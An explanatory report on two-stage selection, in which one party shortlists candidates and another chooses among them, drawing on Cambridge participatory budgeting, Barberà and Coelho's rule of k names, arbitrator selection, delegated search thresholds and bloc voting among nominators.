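# Two-stage selection: nominating a shortlist and making the final choice

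## What two-stage selection is and how to judge it

In two-stage selection, one party cuts a pool of candidates down to a shortlist and another party picks the winner from that list. Companies use it when recruiters screen applicants and a manager interviews the few who are left. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, uses it for participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of the public budget.

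In the cycle that ended in March 2026, Cambridge residents submitted over 1,100 ideas. Nearly 80 volunteers, whom the city calls delegates, worked in committees from October to February to research and consolidate the ideas and turn those that remained into costed proposals. Twenty of these proposals reached the ballot. According to the City of Cambridge (2026), 10,172 residents aged 12 and over then voted, and nine projects, including rain gardens, rat control and a set of basketball courts, won a total of $1,032,000. About one resident in twelve voted, based on the population of 121,186 given by The Harvard Independent.

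The delegates share control of the shortlist with city staff, who check each proposal for need, impact, feasibility and cost. The current cycle is smaller, with $500,000 to spend. Under its rules, set out in the City of Cambridge's *Submit your Idea!*, the City Manager and staff approve the 20 proposals that go on the ballot. A resident may vote for up to five of them but cannot vote for an idea that is not on the ballot.

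The first stage removed about 98% of the submitted ideas, and the public vote removed a little over half of the rest. The 98% is somewhat too high, because several ideas can end up in one proposal. Still, explaining why Cambridge got rain gardens and not something else requires looking at the delegates' work at least as closely as at the vote.

### Terms and notation

A candidate is anything that can be selected, such as a person, a project, an AI model, a model's answer or a research proposal. A nominator helps decide which candidates go on the shortlist (some papers use "proposer" or "shortlister" instead). The chooser must pick the winner from the shortlist. The chooser can be one person or many people (ten thousand in Cambridge).

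In this report, n is the number of candidates, m is the number of nominators and k is the length of the shortlist. If the nominators make the shortlist by voting, each votes for v candidates, and the k candidates with the most votes are listed. In *On the rule of k names*, Barberà and Coelho (2004) gave the name "rule of k names" to procedures in which nominators list exactly k candidates and a chooser appoints one of them. A rule of k names that uses this kind of vote to make the list is a v-rule.

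In *HybridQuestion*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a procedure to find the most important scientific questions for 2026, and all four letters have definite values in it. They asked six language models for 100 questions each. Each model then cast 100 votes over the pooled 600 questions, and the 100 with the most votes went forward.

| | Meaning | Cambridge, 2025–26 | Six language models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
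| n | candidates | over 1,100 | 600 |
| m | nominators | nearly 80, plus city staff | 6 |
| v | votes per nominator | not fixed (committee work) | 100 |
| k | length of the shortlist | 20 | 100 |

(The five votes of a Cambridge resident belong to the second stage, so they are not v.)

The six models acted as nominators. *Shortlisting* (Elkind, Han and Xia, 2026) gives a more common example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's judgements. The model generates a few of the many answers it could give, and human raters compare them. The model is the nominator and its answers are the candidates.

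An AI system can also be the chooser. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed shopping agents a page of eight products and had each agent buy one. Claude Sonnet 4 bought a particular fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it about 25% of the time from the same eight, so the result depends on the chooser as well as the shortlist. AI models can also be the candidates, as when a company tries out three of the dozens on sale before it pays for one.

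People and machines can also share a role. After the six models had made their list, Zhao and colleagues had a panel of 30 people and 70 AI agents, with equal votes, cut the 100 questions to 30. A second panel, of 10 professors and 30 AI agents, cut the 30 to 10, and each professor's vote counted seven times. People therefore held 30% of the vote on the first panel and 70% on the second.

### Why anyone splits the task

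The length of the list determines how much the nominators and the chooser each decide. The nominators decide everything when k = 1, since the chooser can only take the one name on offer, and the chooser decides everything when k = n, since the nominators have removed nobody. Elkind and colleagues note that when there are several winners, the shortlisters make the whole decision if the list is exactly as long as the number of winners, as happens in representative democracy. A list of all the candidates, they add, amounts to a direct vote. If the Cambridge delegates had put forward only nine projects, all within the budget, the residents would have had nothing to decide.

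Anything between those limits needs a justification, because splitting a decision takes extra time and can lose good candidates. The simplest justification is that the chooser has fewer options to consider. Few residents would read 1,100 ideas carefully. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) build this into their model in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, where the second party sees only the k items that the first party passes on. This reduction in effort also separates shortlisting from a run-off election, in which the same voters make both cuts. Elkind and colleagues point out that a run-off saves no effort, since the voters must consider the full set of candidates anyway.

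The share of proposals that the first stage has to cut varies a good deal. Rey, Endriss and de Haan (2020), in *Shortlisting Rules and Incentives in an End-to-End Model for Participatory Budgeting*, cite a shortlisting rate of around 30% for projects in Lisbon between 2008 and 2012, far higher than in Cambridge (though a Lisbon "project" and a Cambridge "idea" may not be the same sort of thing). They also point out that the first stage shows people ideas they had not thought of and so could not have voted for. In their worked example, all five participants like the same project best, but only one has it in mind at the start. Once it is on the shortlist, all five vote for it.

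The other justification for two stages is that they divide power between two sides, and it applies even when the final chooser has time to consider every candidate. Barberà and Coelho report that in the early sixth century, in parts of Eastern Europe, the clergy and chief citizens chose three names and the archbishop picked the bishop from those three. The nominators could keep out a man they could not stand, provided they had three others to name, and the archbishop could pass over any two of the three. Barberà and Coelho think it reasonable to assume that institutions adopt such rules when they want some balance between the two sides, but they have no direct evidence of what the founders intended.

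What a good nominator does depends on the reason for having two stages. If the only purpose is to save the chooser's attention, the ideal nominator lists what it predicts the chooser would like. A nominator that did this when the purpose was to share power would be giving up its share. Cambridge's process serves both purposes, because the delegates spare voters a great deal of reading, and the city can use its staff's power of approval to keep out projects that it judges infeasible or that conflict with its policies.

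### Four kinds of criteria

*Shortlisting* is a research agenda with definitions and small examples but no theorems. It contains the most general scheme for judging a shortlist. Elkind and colleagues distinguish the shortlisters, who make the list, from the agents, who vote on it. The shortlisters may be a sample of the agents, outside experts or a mixture, and they usually know only part of what the agents want. There are four kinds of criteria, because either group can be satisfied or dissatisfied with either the list or the final outcome.

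Elkind and colleagues give priority to how good the outcome is in the agents' own judgment. Their criterion, recovery, requires the final decision to be as good as if everyone had considered all the candidates. For a property X that a good decision should have, a procedure satisfies X-recovery if the decision the agents reach by voting on the shortlist always has property X when measured against their preferences over the whole pool, whatever those preferences are. For example, if X is "no other candidate has more supporters", the shortlist must always include a candidate with the most supporters. A stricter version requires the shortlist to reproduce the result that a vote on the full pool would have given under a chosen voting rule.

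This standard is hard to meet and harder to check. Nominators who know nothing of the agents' preferences can guarantee recovery only by listing every candidate, because any they leave out might have been the favourite. A longer list makes recovery easier but uses up the attention that the shortlist was supposed to save. Nobody knows what Cambridge would have chosen from all 1,100 ideas, since the city never held that vote. Rey and colleagues describe participants who had not thought of their own favourite project. Such participants would have trouble even stating their preferences over the full pool. Elkind and colleagues themselves call the definition a bit vague. It is most useful as a target in models or experiments, where someone knows the full preferences and can test whether the target is met.

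A shortlist can pass the recovery test and still seem bad to the voters. Suppose five of 20 projects go on the ballot and one wins. Half the voters approve of project B, and project A has even more support. A ballot that includes A but not B gives the same winner as a vote on all 20 projects would. But the voters who approve of B find it missing, and they may feel manipulated and not vote next time. Elkind and colleagues count this as a failure of the shortlist, whichever project wins.

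The shortlisters' own view of the outcome matters for two reasons. Shortlisters who care who wins will try to steer the result, and a good procedure should make some use of those efforts or at least limit the harm. Shortlisters may also resemble the agents, in which case an outcome that pleases the shortlisters is a convenient proxy for one that pleases the agents. The list itself can also be judged by the shortlisters' preferences, which is close to the familiar problem of electing a committee. But the best committee can be a poor shortlist, because it may leave out a compromise that every voter ranks second.

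### Two yardsticks

All four criteria take preferences as given. They differ in whose preferences they count and what they apply those preferences to. So the first way to judge a two-stage procedure is by whose preferences the outcome serves. This test suits Cambridge, where no fact settles whether concrete barriers for bike lanes are better than basketball courts.

Other selections do have a right answer. Donahue and colleagues imagine a doctor who must put one of n labels on a medical record. An algorithm shows her its top k labels and she picks one. Doctor and algorithm want the same thing and both make mistakes, so there is no power to divide, and the yardstick is how often the best candidate wins. That probability is a product of two others:

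P(best candidate wins) = P(it is on the shortlist) × P(the chooser picks it, given that it is there).

The first factor is the coverage of the shortlist. If the nominator lengthens the list only by adding names at the bottom, coverage cannot fall, but each added name gives the chooser another chance to go wrong. With one name on the list (k = 1), the result is exactly as good as the algorithm alone, and with all n candidates on it (k = n), exactly as good as the doctor alone. Donahue and colleagues look for values of k in between at which the algorithm and doctor together pick the best candidate more often than either would alone, which they call complementarity.

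Many real selections need to be judged by both standards. Two members of a hiring committee may disagree because one has misread the applications or because they want different things from the new colleague, and it is hard to tell from outside which is the reason.

### Three ideas from game theory

When the nominator and the chooser want different things, each has to take the other into account. In an example from Barberà and Coelho, one nominator ranks four candidates a, b, c, d, from best to worst, and one chooser ranks them c, b, a, d. The nominator must shortlist two.

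Backward induction solves such a game from its last move. The chooser moves last and takes whichever listed candidate she likes better: b from {a, b}, c from {a, c}, and a from {a, d}. The nominator foresees this, so he lists a with d, whom neither of them wants, and gets a, his favourite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that the method works for games that end after a known number of moves and in which each player knows everything that has happened so far. A chooser who sees the shortlist has that knowledge.

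A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, such that no player would gain by changing only his or her own. Backward induction always leads to a Nash equilibrium, but there may be others. Suppose the chooser announces that she will appoint d if she gets {a, d}. If the nominator believes her, the best he can do is list {a, b}, from which she appoints b. Neither would gain by changing plans alone, and her threat has changed the outcome from a to b without her having to carry it out. Backward induction rules out this threat because a chooser who was actually given {a, d} would prefer to appoint a. Barberà and Coelho analyse both kinds of equilibrium because committees and choosers usually deal with each other repeatedly, which may make a threat credible.

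An outcome is Pareto efficient when no other candidate would be better for one party and no worse for the others. In the example, every candidate except d is efficient, since moving from a, b or c to another candidate makes somebody worse off. Efficiency is a weak requirement that leaves open who gets their way, yet a Nash equilibrium can still fail it. Suppose both parties rank the candidates a, b, c, d from best to worst, and the list must have three names. The chooser plans to take b whenever b is listed and c when it is not. The nominator then gains nothing by listing a, so he may as well list b, c and d, and b is the chooser's best pick from that list. Both would prefer a, but neither can get it by changing only their own plan.

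## How list length divides power between one nominator and one chooser

In the four-candidate example from Barberà and Coelho, the nominator ranks the candidates a, b, c, d and the chooser ranks them c, b, a, d. The nominator knows the chooser's ranking. If he must list two candidates, he can get a by pairing it with d. If he must list three, he can't get a, because any list of three that includes a also includes b or c, and the chooser prefers both to a. His best list is then {a, b, d}, from which she chooses b. If he must list all four, she chooses c.

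The winners for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are therefore a, a, b and c. Going from one name to two gives the chooser a formal choice but doesn't change the winner, because the nominator can list a with d, whom nobody wants. The chooser starts to gain at three names, because d is the only candidate she likes less than a, so the list must also include someone she prefers to a.

### Filler candidates

Candidate d is last in both rankings and never wins, but the nominator needs d on the list for a to win. If d withdraws, he must list two of the remaining three. He can then list a only with b or c, and the chooser prefers either of them to a. His best list is {a, b}, from which the chooser picks b.

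| Length of list (k) | Nominator's best list | Winner | Winner if d does not stand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | {a} | a | a |
| 2 | {a, d} | a | b |
| 3 | {a, b, d} | b | c |
| 4 | {a, b, c, d} | c | (only three candidates) |

Barberà and Coelho point out that the filler candidate d helps the nominator and harms the chooser at some list lengths, and never does the opposite. The last two columns show that adding one filler candidate helps the nominator exactly as much as shortening the list by one name.

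A near copy of the nominator's favourite serves the same purpose. Suppose a fifth candidate enters who resembles a but whom both parties like slightly less. With a list of three, the nominator can now put forward a, the copy and d, and a wins instead of b. Barberà and Coelho mention both tricks as obvious ways to manipulate the rule but don't analyse them formally. A chooser negotiating over the length of the list should therefore also ask who is allowed to stand.

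### Vetoes and threats

A chooser who picks one of k names turns down the other k − 1. Barberà and Coelho show that giving the chooser a list of k names is equivalent, in a qualified sense, to letting the chooser veto k − 1 candidates and then letting the nominator appoint any of the rest.

The care is needed because a veto is more powerful when used strategically. With a list of two, the chooser in the example gets the same result as if she had vetoed d, her last choice, and left the nominator to appoint a. But if she really had one veto to use before he appointed anyone, she would veto a instead, and he would then appoint b.

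A believable threat to take d from {a, d} would get her b as well. With a list of three, she would have to threaten to pass over both a and b whenever anyone else is listed, and his best reply would be a list that contains c. The equivalence with vetoes covers all these possibilities together. It holds for strong Nash equilibria, which are sets of plans that no player or group of players, including both together, could abandon with a gain for everyone in the group. The strong equilibria lead to a or b with two names, and to b or c with three.

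Backward induction always gives the worst of these outcomes for the chooser, so credible threats can only help her. At best, they get her the candidate she likes most among the nominator's top k, because k − 1 refusals are enough to rule out the others in that group. The nominator may not believe her threats, but a president who fills many posts from the same court's lists might accept one bad appointment so that her later threats are believed.

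### The general rule

Without threats, when the nominator shortlists k of n candidates, the winner is his favourite among the chooser's top n − k + 1.

The winner must be the chooser's favourite among the k names on the list, so she ranks at least k − 1 people below the winner. The winner therefore comes from her top n − k + 1 of the n candidates. The nominator can get anyone he likes from that group by listing that person with her bottom k − 1, because she prefers that person to everyone else on the list. The winner is always Pareto efficient, since the nominator could also have got any candidate the chooser likes better, but he preferred the winner.

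Each name added to the list thus leaves the nominator with one fewer candidate he can get chosen, starting from the bottom of the chooser's ranking. The first losses matter little to him, because often he does not want the candidates she dislikes most either.

### Which length is fair

In *Balancing the Power to Appoint Officers*, Barberà and Coelho (2013) ask which list length k a neutral designer would pick without knowing what the two parties will want. As an illustration, they assume that each party's ranking is random and independent of the other's, and they measure satisfaction by the winner's rank, where 1 is best.

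The nominator can get any of s = n − k + 1 candidates chosen. His favourite among them is equally likely to hold any of the top s places in the chooser's ranking, so its average rank in her ranking is (s + 1)/2, or (n − k + 2)/2. In his own ranking, the s candidates sit at random places among the n. They divide the other n − s candidates into s + 1 groups of equal average size, one of which ranks above his favourite of the s. Its average rank in his ranking is therefore 1 + (n − s)/(s + 1) = (n + 1)/(n − k + 2).

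These formulas assume that the nominator knows the chooser's ranking. Barberà and Coelho also consider a nominator who knows nothing about it and lists his own k favourites. The two formulas then swap, so the winner's average rank is (k + 1)/2 in the nominator's ranking and (n + 1)/(k + 1) in the chooser's. For ten candidates, the results are as follows.

| k | Informed nominator: his rank | Her rank | Uninformed nominator: his rank | Her rank |
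| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 3.67 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 1.38 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 1.57 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.83 |
| 6 | 1.83 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.57 |
| 7 | 2.20 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.38 |
| 8 | 2.75 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 1.22 |
| 9 | 3.67 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 5.50 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 1.00 |

With ten candidates, an appointment by lottery would give each side an average rank of 5.5. With a list of three, which is common in practice, an informed nominator nearly always gets one of his top two, while the chooser does only one place better than with a lottery. The fairest length is seven, which gives him an average rank of 2.2 and her 2.5. Seven also gives the lowest sum of the two ranks and the highest product of the two sides' gains over a lottery. Barberà and Coelho prove that these three standards always pick the same list length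 when there is one nominator, and that it is never less than half the number of candidates. The fairest list includes a larger share of the candidates when the pool is larger. With 100 candidates, it has 88 names.

The chooser gains real influence only when the list is so long that the nominator runs out of candidates she dislikes. With a shorter list, a nominator who knows her preferences can surround the person he wants with people she likes less. If he lists five of ten candidates, for example, four of them can be the ones she likes least.

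Barberà and Coelho explain real institutions' use of three-name lists partly by the fact that they have many nominators who disagree with each other, which weakens the nominating side and shortens the fair list. Imperfect knowledge of the chooser's preferences also shortens it. If the nominator knows nothing of those preferences, the fairest list has four names for ten candidates and three for seven. With seven candidates, each side then gets its second choice on average, while an informed nominator would have to list five names for the split to be fair. Barberà and Coelho treat the two cases as lower and upper bounds, since both extremes are unrealistic. But they consider good information the more realistic assumption, so ignorance can't be their whole explanation.

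If the nominator believes the chooser's threats, she gets her favourite among his top k. The figures are the same when he lists his top k because he doesn't know her preferences. A list of three may therefore be fairer than it looks when the two sides deal with each other year after year.

The assumption of independent rankings matters too. If the two rankings are instead exact opposites, the chooser's top n − k + 1 candidates are the nominator's bottom n − k + 1, and his favorite among these is his kth choice. With ten candidates and a list of three, he gets his third choice and she gets her eighth. The fair length falls to k = (n + 1)/2, where each side gets its median candidate.

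### A list of just over half the candidates

A shortlist of (n + 1)/2 names has a stronger justification than its fairness to two parties with opposite preferences. In *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight studied how two parties to a dispute, such as a union and an employer, should choose an arbitrator. Many arbitration agencies use a procedure called veto-rank. Both parties receive the same n names, where n is odd. Simultaneously and independently, each party strikes out (n − 1)/2 names and ranks the rest. The arbitrator is the person with the best combined rank among those neither party struck out, and a lottery breaks ties.

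If both parties are honest, the winner is efficient and at least as good for each party as that party's median candidate. But a party may do better by being dishonest. Suppose there are five arbitrators, and the union ranks them a, b, c, d, e while the employer ranks them b, a, c, d, e. Honest parties both strike out d and e, and a lottery decides between a and b. The union can do better by striking out b instead of d, since a then wins for certain. The employer has the same reason to strike out a. If both do this, a and b are eliminated and c wins, though both parties prefer a and b to c.

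De Clippel and colleagues prove that no procedure in which the parties act simultaneously guarantees, in every Nash equilibrium and for every pair of rankings, a winner who is efficient and at least as good for each party as its median candidate. They therefore looked at procedures in which the parties take turns. They wanted as few turns as possible, because people are bad at long chains of backward induction, and they wanted the guarantee to hold whichever party goes first. Exactly one pattern of outcomes meets these conditions in two moves. A simple way to produce it is for one party to list (n + 1)/2 of the n candidates and for the other to pick the arbitrator from that list.

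By the general rule, a list of this length makes the winner the nominator's favourite among the chooser's top (n + 1)/2 candidates, so the chooser gets her median or better. The nominator can also get his median or better, because his own top (n + 1)/2 must share at least one candidate with hers. The two groups have n + 1 places in total, and there are only n candidates. No other length gives both guarantees. When the rankings are exact opposites, a longer list leaves the nominator with someone below his median, and a shorter one leaves the chooser with someone below hers.

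In the example with five arbitrators, the union would list a, d and e, and the employer would choose a. The names d and e are filler. The procedure is working as designed, although an observer who saw only the list might think the union had proposed one serious candidate and two insulting ones.

No agency used this procedure when de Clippel and colleagues proposed it, so they tested it against veto-rank in a laboratory. They also examined New Jersey arbitration cases from 1985 to 1996 to see whether their assumptions were realistic. Unions and employers often struck out the same people, which suggests that their preferences were not simply opposed. In 249 instances, an employer ranked the same two arbitrators twice without having seen either at work in between, and in about a third of these it reversed its ranking. De Clippel and colleagues read this as a sign of strategic play, though an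 employer could also have changed its mind or had a different sort of case the second time.

### Who gets to nominate

When the list has (n + 1)/2 names, both sides are guaranteed their median, but they still care who makes the list. The union gets *a* if it nominates and *b* if the employer does. In *On the advantages and disadvantages of being the first mover*, Barberà and Coelho (2018) asked when two parties could agree on the roles in advance because one prefers to nominate and the other to choose. They found that agreement may be impossible, depending on the setting.

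Barberà and Coelho (2024), in *Mechanisms to Appoint Arbitrator Panels or Sets of Judges by Compromise*, prove that two parties who know each other's rankings prefer the same role, whatever those rankings are. When there is a single winner, the role they prefer depends on whether their top n − k + 1 candidates overlap, where n is the number of candidates and k is the number of names on the list. If these groups overlap, the winner comes from the overlap whoever nominates, and the nominator gets his favourite from it, so both want to nominate. If they don't overlap, the winner comes from the chooser's group and lies outside the nominator's, so both want to choose. The groups always overlap when the list has (n + 1)/2 names or fewer, so the parties will then compete for the right to nominate unless the same candidate would win either way.

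In *Compromising on compromise rules*, Barberà and Coelho (2022) made this conflict part of the procedure by letting the parties settle both the roles and the length of the list. In one version, based on an idea of the economist Hervé Moulin, one party sets the list length k and the other then decides whether to nominate or to choose, much as one person cuts a cake and the other takes the first slice. The party that sets k has a reason to pick a length at which the two roles are worth about the same.

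In the four-candidate example, that length is three. If the party that ranks the candidates a, b, c, d nominates, it gets b, as before. If the other party nominates, it gets whichever of a and b it prefers, which is also b. A list of two would be worse for whoever sets the length, because the other party would choose to nominate and get its favourite.

The winner under this procedure always belongs to the unanimity compromise set, which contains the first candidates to appear in both parties' rankings as one reads down them one place at a time. Here the first choices are a and c, and the top two are {a, b} and {c, b}, so b is the compromise. Sometimes two candidates appear at the same depth, which gives the party that moves second a small advantage.

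Adding filler candidates doesn't help the nominator under these rules, which Barberà and Coelho describe as robust to the strategic inclusion of candidates. If d withdraws from the example, b is still the first name to appear in both rankings, and the party that sets the length asks for two names instead of three. With a fixed k, however, every extra candidate at the bottom of the chooser's ranking shifts power to the nominator.

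### Several winners

Disputes over large sums often go before three arbitrators, and courts may have several vacancies at once. The nominator then lists k candidates and the chooser appoints w of them. In their paper on panels, Barberà and Coelho show that the nominator gets his w favourites among the chooser's top n − k + w. This is the earlier rule when w = 1.

The chooser's power now depends on k − w, the number of names she can turn down. The Brazilian Superior Court of Justice sends the President a list with two more names than there are vacancies. The President therefore turns down two names out of three when there is one vacancy, but only two out of six when there are four, so filling posts together favours the court.

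Barberà and Coelho work through a case with six candidates and four seats. Party 1 ranks the candidates p, q, r, s, t, u and Party 2 ranks them p, q, u, s, t, r. With a list of five, p, q, s and t win the seats whichever party nominates. The candidates left out are r and u, each ranked third by one party and last by the other.

Whether this is a good panel depends on how the parties value groups of people. Each party gets its first, second, fourth and fifth choices. If they had appointed p, q, r and u instead, each would have had its first, second, third and sixth. A cautious party, which fears a hostile member more than it values a friendly one, prefers the first panel. A party that most wants friendly members prefers the alternative. Shortlisting guarantees an efficient panel only if at least one party is cautious.

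For parties that want friends, Barberà and Coelho suggest letting each side appoint some of the members outright. If Party 1 appoints one member and Party 2 the other three, Party 1 doesn't use its pick on p or q, because it knows Party 2 will appoint them anyway. Party 1 appoints r, Party 2 appoints p, q and u, and they get the panel that both prefer.

In *Adversarial Selection*, Cohen, Klement and colleagues (2026) instead aim to pick a small group that is representative of a large one. One of their cases is mass litigation in the United States, where a judge with many similar lawsuits may try a few first to learn what the rest are worth. This helps only if those few are typical, but the judge doesn't know which cases are strong. The opposing sides do know, and each wants to try the cases that favor it.

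The Quantile Mechanism uses several shortlists at once. Suppose a judge wants to try three of 15 cases, numbered from 1 (the strongest for the plaintiffs) to 15 (the weakest). The plaintiffs divide the cases into one set of three and two sets of five, leaving two out, and the defendant then picks one case from each set. The plaintiffs know the defendant will take the weakest case in each set, so they put cases 1 to 3 in the small set, 4 to 8 in the next and 9 to 13 in the last, and leave out 14 and 15. The defendant picks 3, 8 and 13, which are the middle cases in each third of the ranking. The same three cases are chosen if the defendant makes the sets and the plaintiffs pick.

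A single shortlist would give a poor picture of the pool. If the plaintiffs listed nine cases and the defendant chose three, the general rule would give cases 7, 8 and 9. These are a fair compromise between the two sides, but they don't show how strong or weak the other cases are.

In general, when n is an odd multiple of w, the maker of the sets forms w − 1 sets of n/w candidates each and one set of just over half that size. Cohen and colleagues prove that the resulting sample of w is closer to the whole population than any other sample of that size on each of three standard statistical measures. One of these is the largest gap between the share of the population and the share of the sample at or below a given rank. In a simulation with 972 items, the 12 that the mechanism selected did as well on this measure as random samples of 259 did on average. With a single winner, only the smaller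 set remains. It has (n + 1)/2 members, and the mechanism becomes the shortlist of de Clippel and colleagues.

These results depend on both sides knowing the true order. If their rankings differ, each side still does at least as well as it would against a perfect opponent, but the sample may be less representative. If only one side knows the order, Cohen and colleagues propose that it divide the items into equal sets and draw one item at random from each. The informed side then can't shift the sample's average in its favour, and if it dislikes risk, it has a reason to group similar items together.

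### When the chooser sees only what the nominator brings

In every case so far, the chooser could have named every option in the pool, but often she can't. A competition regulator, for example, sees the merger that two companies propose but not the other ways they could have structured it. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, ask how much a chooser loses by leaving the search to someone with different interests.

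In their main model, the nominator finds n candidates, each drawn independently from the same probability distribution. Every candidate has one value for the chooser and another for the nominator, and neither value is negative. He brings her one candidate, and she accepts or rejects it. If she rejects it, both get zero. She knows n and the distribution, but she never sees the other n − 1 candidates. (With several nominators, each would also have to reckon with what the others might bring.)

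The length of the list no longer matters when the chooser can't see the pool. A list of seven from ten known candidates gave her power because the nominator ran out of filler. With a hidden pool, he can keep back the candidates she would have liked, and she can't find out. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that she gains nothing by asking him for more names or any other kind of report. She could get the same results as under any other procedure by announcing which candidates are acceptable and letting him propose one.

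The chooser's power therefore lies in refusing candidates. Kleinberg and Kleinberg recommend that she accept any candidate whose value to her exceeds a threshold θ, fixed in advance. They set θ at the median of the highest value among n randomly drawn candidates, so the nominator has a one-half chance of finding at least one she will accept. (If many candidates have exactly the value θ, she may have to accept those as well.) With this threshold, she can expect at least half of what she would get if she saw all n candidates and took the best one herself. The guarantee holds whatever the nominator wants, even if she doesn't know what that is.

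Take two candidates, each worth anything from 0 to 100 to the chooser with equal probability, and a nominator whose tastes are the exact opposite of hers. If she could see both, she would get 67 on average. If she accepts anything, he brings the worse one, which is worth 33 on average. The median of the better of two draws is 70.7. With that threshold, the possibilities are:

- Neither candidate passes (probability 0.50), and she gets nothing.
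- Exactly one passes (probability 0.41). He has to bring that one, and it is worth 85 on average.
- Both pass (probability 0.09). He brings the worse of the two, which is worth 80 on average.

Her average is 42, or 63% of what she would get by doing the search herself. The advantage of a threshold grows with the number of candidates the nominator can pick from, as the same calculation for ten candidates shows.

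| Chooser's average result | Two candidates | Ten candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She sees them all and takes the best | 67 | 91 |
| She accepts anything | 33 | 9 |
| She accepts only above the median of the best draw | 42 | 48 |
| She uses the best threshold against this nominator | 55 | 78 |

The last row shows that the median threshold can be far from the best one. Against this nominator, she should accept anything above 41 with two candidates and anything above 77 with ten. But she can work out these thresholds only if she knows his tastes.

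The proof that she always gets at least half is short. The best of the n candidates can't be worth more than θ plus the sum of the amounts by which individual candidates exceed θ. With probability one half, at least one candidate passes the threshold, and she gets θ plus the chosen candidate's excess over it. The θ part gives her half of θ on average. Whenever a candidate passes, the probability that no others do is at least one half, and the nominator must then bring that one. So she also gets at least half of each candidate's excess on average.

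Kleinberg and Kleinberg took this argument from work on prophet inequalities, which concerns a gambler who sees prizes one at a time and must take or refuse each before seeing the next. A nominator who goes down his own ranking and stops at the first acceptable candidate makes the same sequence of decisions. The "prophet" is someone who knows all the prizes beforehand, like a chooser who can see the whole pool.

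No rule can guarantee the chooser more than half of what she would get by seeing all the candidates herself. In one example, nearly all candidates are worth 1 to her and one in 200 is worth 100. The nominator finds two candidates and prefers ordinary ones. If she could see both, she would get about 2 on average, half of it from the rare cases where one is exceptional. If she accepts ordinary candidates, he almost always brings one, and she gets about 1. If she insists on exceptional ones, she nearly always gets nothing and again averages about 1.

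The chooser can expect more if the nominator's tastes are unrelated to hers. A somewhat lower threshold, which at least one candidate passes 63% of the time, then guarantees her 63% of the best value. If she can also see how much he gains from his proposal, the guarantee approaches 74.5% as the number of candidates grows. To reach it, she must demand more for herself when a proposal is very good for him.

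Kleinberg and Kleinberg extend the argument to searches that cost money. Both sides know the options and what each would be worth, but the nominator has to pay to find out whether an option is feasible. The chooser scores each option by dividing the cost of checking it by the chance that it is feasible, then subtracting the result from its value to her. An option worth 10 that costs 1 to check and has a 50% chance of being feasible scores 8. If she accepts only options whose score meets a set threshold, she is again guaranteed half of what she could achieve by searching herself, net of costs. If the nominator can check only a limited number of options, a similar rule guarantees her about 32%.

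All these guarantees hold only if the chooser keeps her word. In the example with two candidates, she ends up with nobody half the time, although in most of those cases the nominator has found someone worth more than zero to her. If he brings her a candidate worth 60, she would rather accept than get zero. A nominator who expects her to give in will ignore the threshold and bring his own favourite, which leaves her with 33. The threat to appoint d has the same problem. A threshold is more believable if the chooser would lose something by backing down, as might a regulator that has published its rules and will have to apply them to the next merger too.

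## How blocs and voting rules among several nominators decide who is listed

When several nominators make the list, they can disagree about who belongs on it, so they need a voting rule, such as a v-rule, which gives each nominator v votes. The choice of v can affect who wins as much as the length of the list does.

Suppose five nominators draw up a list of three names. Three form a bloc that ranks the candidates a, b, c, d, e, from best to worst. The other two form a bloc with the opposite ranking. The chooser ranks the candidates e, b, a, d, c, so she agrees with the minority about who is best.

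When each nominator has three votes (v = 3), the majority gives a, c and d three votes each. The minority can't give anyone more than two, so a, c and d make up the list and the chooser picks a. As with a single nominator, c and d are there only to fill the list.

Each nominator has one vote, so the majority has only three. The minority puts both of its votes on e, and the majority can give two votes to only one candidate, so e is sure of a place on the shortlist. The chooser likes e best, so e wins even though three of the five nominators rank e last.

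If each nominator has two votes, the majority can give two votes to each of three candidates, but the minority can also give two votes to e, so the majority can at best force a tie. If ties go to the candidate the chooser prefers, e wins. If they go to the candidate the majority prefers, e stays off the list, but the majority still can't get a chosen. When it votes for a, c and d, the minority gives two votes to b, who beats d on the tie-break, and the chooser picks b from {a, b, c}.

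| Votes per nominator (v) | Votes the majority can give each of three candidates | Votes the minority can give one candidate | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | a |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | b or e, depending on the tie-break |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | e |

The general condition is plain arithmetic and not a quoted theorem, though it agrees with a formula that Barberà and Coelho give for the smallest group that can impose a whole list. A bloc of M nominators has M × v votes. To shut out q opponents whatever they do, it must give k candidates at least q + 1 votes each. It can do so only if

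M × v ≥ k × (q + 1).

If M × v is less than k × q, the minority is sure of at least one place. Between those two limits, the outcome depends on the tie-break.

The majority therefore needs more than k/(k + v) of the nominators to be safe. This threshold is one half when v = k, three quarters when v = 1 and k = 3 (the values for choosing rectors of Brazil's public universities), and five eighths when v = 3 and k = 5 (the values for Chile's Supreme Court).

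### Two opposed blocs

Barberà and Coelho call nominators polarised when they form two blocs of unequal size with exactly opposite rankings. To predict the result, they look for a strong Nash equilibrium, in which no group of nominators could all gain by changing their votes together. They assume that the chooser picks her favourite from whatever list she gets.

An ordinary Nash equilibrium is of little use here. If all five nominators in the example vote for c, d and e, none of them can change the list alone, so even those votes form an equilibrium. They don't form a strong equilibrium, because the three members of the majority could change their votes together and get a.

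Polarised nominators always have exactly one strong equilibrium outcome, provided that ties follow the ranking of the chooser or of one of the blocs. When ties follow the majority's ranking, there are three possibilities:

- If the majority can fill the list, it gets its favourite among the chooser's top n − k + 1 candidates, just as a single nominator would.
- If the minority can force one name onto the list, the chooser gets her favourite of all the candidates.
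- If neither is possible, the chooser gets her favourite among the majority's top k.

When ties follow the chooser's or the minority's ranking, the third case also gives the chooser her overall favourite.

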